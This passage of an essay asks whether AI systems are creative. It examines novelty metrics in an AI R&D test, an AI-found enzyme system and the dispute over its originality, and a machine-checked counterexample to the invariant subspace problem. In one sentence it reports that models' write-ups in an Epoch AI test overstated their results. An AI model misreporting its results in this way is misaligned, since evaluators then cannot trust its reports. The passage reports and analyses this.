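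"H-Novelty" ranged from 85% to 94% among the four models whose reasoning was available, but it is a poor measure of historical novelty. A model that uses a well-known trick gets full marks if it doesn't mention where the trick comes from and loses them if it does. Nobody compared the changes with the published record.

The share of kept changes is a better measure, although it counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one. Across the six models, those that kept more changes tended to have smaller total improvements (correlation −0.63), while those with more variable-level novelty tended to have larger ones (0.79). With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant. The individual changes are more informative. Changes to new variables made up 37% of attempts but produced 63% of the total improvement. Among the changes that agents kept, those to new variables lowered the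 error by about 0.14% of its starting value, three times as much as new settings of old variables.

This seems to show that exploring new directions helps, but timing could also explain it. An agent's first attempts necessarily change variables it hasn't altered yet, and the easiest improvements tend to come early. One could separate the two explanations by comparing changes made at the same stage of a run, or by telling some agents to keep trying new variables and seeing whether they finish with better programs than the others.

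The results also don't show how often the models met the standard definition. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 24 of its changes, and 40 of its changes involved new variables. The number of kept changes that involved new variables could be anything from 0 to 24. An evaluator who requires novelty and value in the same idea should count the ideas that have both, since high scores on each measure can come from different ideas.

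Adjusting a training program is much easier than inventing a new way to train. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from the research group Epoch AI, described a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results, so an evaluator should judge a proposal's value by the experiments rather than by the model's description of them.

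Two newer models did better, though they also fell short of a full solution. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of invention. Every test against a past discovery has this problem once the discovery enters the training data. The percentages also measure only value, so an entirely original method with a small gain would score lower than a slight variation on a familiar method with a larger gain.

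### An enzyme system with no known function

Tests like these have a known target, but the search behind a discovery Anthropic announced in September 2026 did not. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude agents found the system in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to 张 (2026), in *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, the search began with a single prompt asking for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They collected about 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

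One of these systems comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene whose role is unclear, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic called it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, such a row stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

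Any creativity in this discovery lies in the idea that the reverse transcriptase, the repeats and the partner gene form one system, since nobody invented the enzymes. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explains that earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase. Anthropic believes that Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

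Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) quotes him as saying that he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, which it reprinted from The New York Times, adds that his team had been sharing its research with the model. Mestre had not published the work, but he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN in October. If he is right, ART was not new in history. It could still have been new to Claude, as calculus was new to Leibniz, but only if the model had not learned of it from Mestre.

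Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that people and existing knowledge guided the search more than the company suggests.

The company's scientific paper offers some evidence that Claude found the repeats for itself. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that the session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also found signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA, so the model could spot the pattern without having read about it. But something it had read may still have affected which enzymes the agents examined or which reports they considered most promising. Anthropic could search its training data for passages from Mestre's drafts, though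 this might miss a paraphrase.

The value of the finding is just as uncertain. In laboratory tests, human scientists found that the row of repeats produced a set of distinct short RNA molecules when a virus infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The repeats therefore probably do something, but nobody knows what, and nothing yet suggests that the system can edit genes. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota stressed that the results are preliminary and don't explain how the system works.

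Whether the finding is effective depends on the goal. If the goal was to find reverse transcriptases worth studying, the search succeeded, but this goal was easy to meet because the agents largely decided for themselves what was worth studying. If the goal was a tool for editing DNA, the finding is an untested proposal. Anthropic points out that CRISPR also began as an odd repeat that somebody noticed, which shows that such a finding can become very valuable, but not how often this happens. To make a better forecast, one could count the other unexplained repeats that biologists have found next to enzymes and see how many turned out to matter.

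Some observers were most impressed by how the discovery was made. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, calls the work a major advance because the AI did most of it alone, but notes that the enzyme system may have no use. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin is more sceptical. He thinks such AI systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

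Bits of selection give a partial measure of the division of labour. Narrowing 200,000 enzymes to 20 reports takes about 13 bits, and by Anthropic's account the agents did all of that narrowing. If people then chose ART from the 20 reports, they added a little over 4 bits. These figures leave out people's decision to search among reverse transcriptases, which may have mattered more than any later choice. They are also valid only if nobody adjusted the search after seeing earlier results. A full record of previous attempts and prompts would show whether anyone did.

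Yoon and colleagues give a good reason to think the agents did more than sort. In an ordinary computer search of DNA, researchers list the features of interest beforehand, so "novelty in such pipelines is prescribed in advance". Yoon and colleagues report that nobody had told Claude to look for repeats. If so, at least the part of the search that led to the discovery had no exact plan in Kronfeldner's or Gaut's sense.

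### A counterexample that a computer can check

The value of Anthropic's next major discovery was much easier to establish. On December 2, 2026, the company released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The proof is five pages long, according to Antipov (2026), *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions while keeping lengths and angles. A standard example is the set of all infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An operator *T* turns each list into another while respecting addition and scaling, and a bounded operator never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if *T* never moves anything out of it.

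For example, the shift operator puts a zero at the front of each list and moves every number one place along:

*T*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, …) = (0, *a*₁, *a*₂, …)

The lists that start with zero form an invariant subspace, because shifting one gives another list that starts with zero. The question was whether every bounded operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, which are the whole space and the zero list alone. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its elements.

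Without the word "closed", the answer would be an easy yes. Starting from any list *x* other than zero, one can form all the finite sums

*c*₀*x* + *c*₁*Tx* + *c*₂*T*²*x* + … + *c*ₙ*T*ⁿ*x*

Applying *T* to such a sum gives another sum of the same kind, so these sums form an invariant subspace. They can't fill the whole space, because it is complete and infinite-dimensional, and they are finite combinations of a countable set of lists. But they may come arbitrarily close to every point, and then the only closed subspace that contains them is the whole space. A counterexample is an operator for which this happens with every nonzero starting list, since a single exception would give the operator a nontrivial closed invariant subspace.

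Claude's operator meets this condition, so the answer is no. The model also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That check could still mislead people if the formal statement differed from the original problem, so the website Go Check Yourself examined the statement separately. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the statement covers Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces, and that three independent checking programs accept the proof. When the auditors removed the word "closed" from the formal statement, the proof failed, as it should.

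Few creative products have such a clear test of effectiveness. Mathematicians posed the problem long before Claude attempted it, and nobody can reinterpret it to suit the result. The answer was also far from obvious. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read each built counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that have lengths but need not have angles. In 2023 Enflo argued that no counterexample exists in Hilbert spaces, and another mathematician, Charles Neville, independently claimed the same, but the new proof shows that both were wrong.

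The construction can be correct without being very interesting. Antipov writes that the computer check succeeded and that it is now up to the scientific community, which is right if the remaining question is what mathematicians can do with the result. At the least, they can stop trying to prove that every operator has such a subspace. If the construction also helps with other problems, it will be much more valuable. Go Check Yourself describes the operator as a stack of small shifting blocks, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already written a step-by-step explanation of how they fit together. Such an early explanation is a good sign, though a famous problem would attract attention even if people learned nothing else from its solution.

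The result is new in history, since any earlier counterexample would already have settled the problem. The method could be less new, because Enflo and Read had already shown that operators without invariant subspaces exist on other spaces. Someone would have to compare the constructions to see whether Claude's blocks are a new idea or a clever adaptation. Either could be creative, but how creative the method is would partly depend on that comparison.

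The checked proof can't show how the model arrived at it. It would read the same whether Claude had thought of the blocks at once or Anthropic had run 10,000 attempts and kept the one that passed. In the release that Go Check Yourself examined, the model gets the credit for the argument, and Anthropic's researchers get the credit for reading and confirming it and improving the presentation. By August 2026, Anthropic had published detailed transcripts for an earlier mathematical result, along with Claude's own explanation of how it found the answer. Anthropic also mentioned that Claude had been sceptical at first and succeeded "after some encouraging prompts". Details like these matter for credit because insisting to a researcher that a solution exists gives them useful information.

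### Four verdicts on the two discoveries

The table applies four of the positions discussed earlier to both discoveries. Neither Brainard nor Hills and Bird have discussed either case, so their verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

| Test | Enzyme system | Missing fact that could change the verdict | Counterexample | Missing fact that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard definition | Original if Claude had not learned of it from Mestre; effectiveness unknown | What the system does, and whether Mestre's drafts reached the model | Creative | Whether the model took the idea from somebody's unpublished work |
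| Hills and Bird | Original, but it is doubtful how much imagination it took | What the agent considered after it saw the repeats | Probably creative | How the model came up with the blocks |
| Brainard | Valuable as knowledge, but probably not Claude's creative achievement | Whether Claude was curious | Valuable as knowledge, but probably not Claude's creative achievement | Whether Claude was curious |
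| Product alone | A new and promising lead, not yet a creative solution | What the system does, and what Mestre's drafts contain | Creative | How closely the construction resembles earlier ones |

The standard definition here uses psychological novelty, so what Claude had already learned matters. Someone who judges the product alone would ask only whether the same idea already existed. Suppose Mestre's drafts turn out to contain the whole finding, and Claude never had access to them. Claude's idea would still be original by the standard definition, but someone who judged only the product and compared it with unpublished work would have to call it a repetition. If they compared it only with published work, the idea would count as new on either test.

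The function of ART matters to both of these tests, but not to Hills and Bird. They judge creativity by imagination, so the idea would be no less creative if the system turned out to do nothing useful, just as Saccheri's failed proofs were creative. Recognising a row of repeats seems closer to careful observation than to imagination. Proposing that the row works together with the enzyme and its neighbour takes more imagination, and so does picturing what the RNA molecules might be for. The session records could show how much of this the agent did before people took over.

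The counterexample is an easier case for Hills and Bird, because somebody or something had to construct the operator rather than find it by looking. They would have judged it the same way even if the checking programs had found a fatal gap, whereas under the standard definition it would then have been a failure, or at best a partly effective attempt.

Brainard's definition fits the enzyme search well in some respects. The agents set out to find something, nobody gave them a complete plan, and people know more as a result. One agent called the DNA "spectacular" when it saw the repeats. A person who said that would probably be curious, but a model trained on human writing might use the word without any curiosity. It would be better evidence of curiosity if an agent had put aside its assigned enzymes to investigate an oddity nobody had asked about, and kept returning to it. Even then, Brainard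 could deny that the agent cared about the answer.

Brainard could more easily credit the people involved. Anthropic's biologists chose the enzymes to search, designed the laboratory tests, and wanted to know what the repeats were for. The counterexample involved less human work, if the researchers did only what the release describes. She might then have to say that a famous problem was solved without anyone being creative. She could still call the proof original, correct and important, but anyone who finds the conclusion hard to accept has a reason to drop curiosity from the definition.
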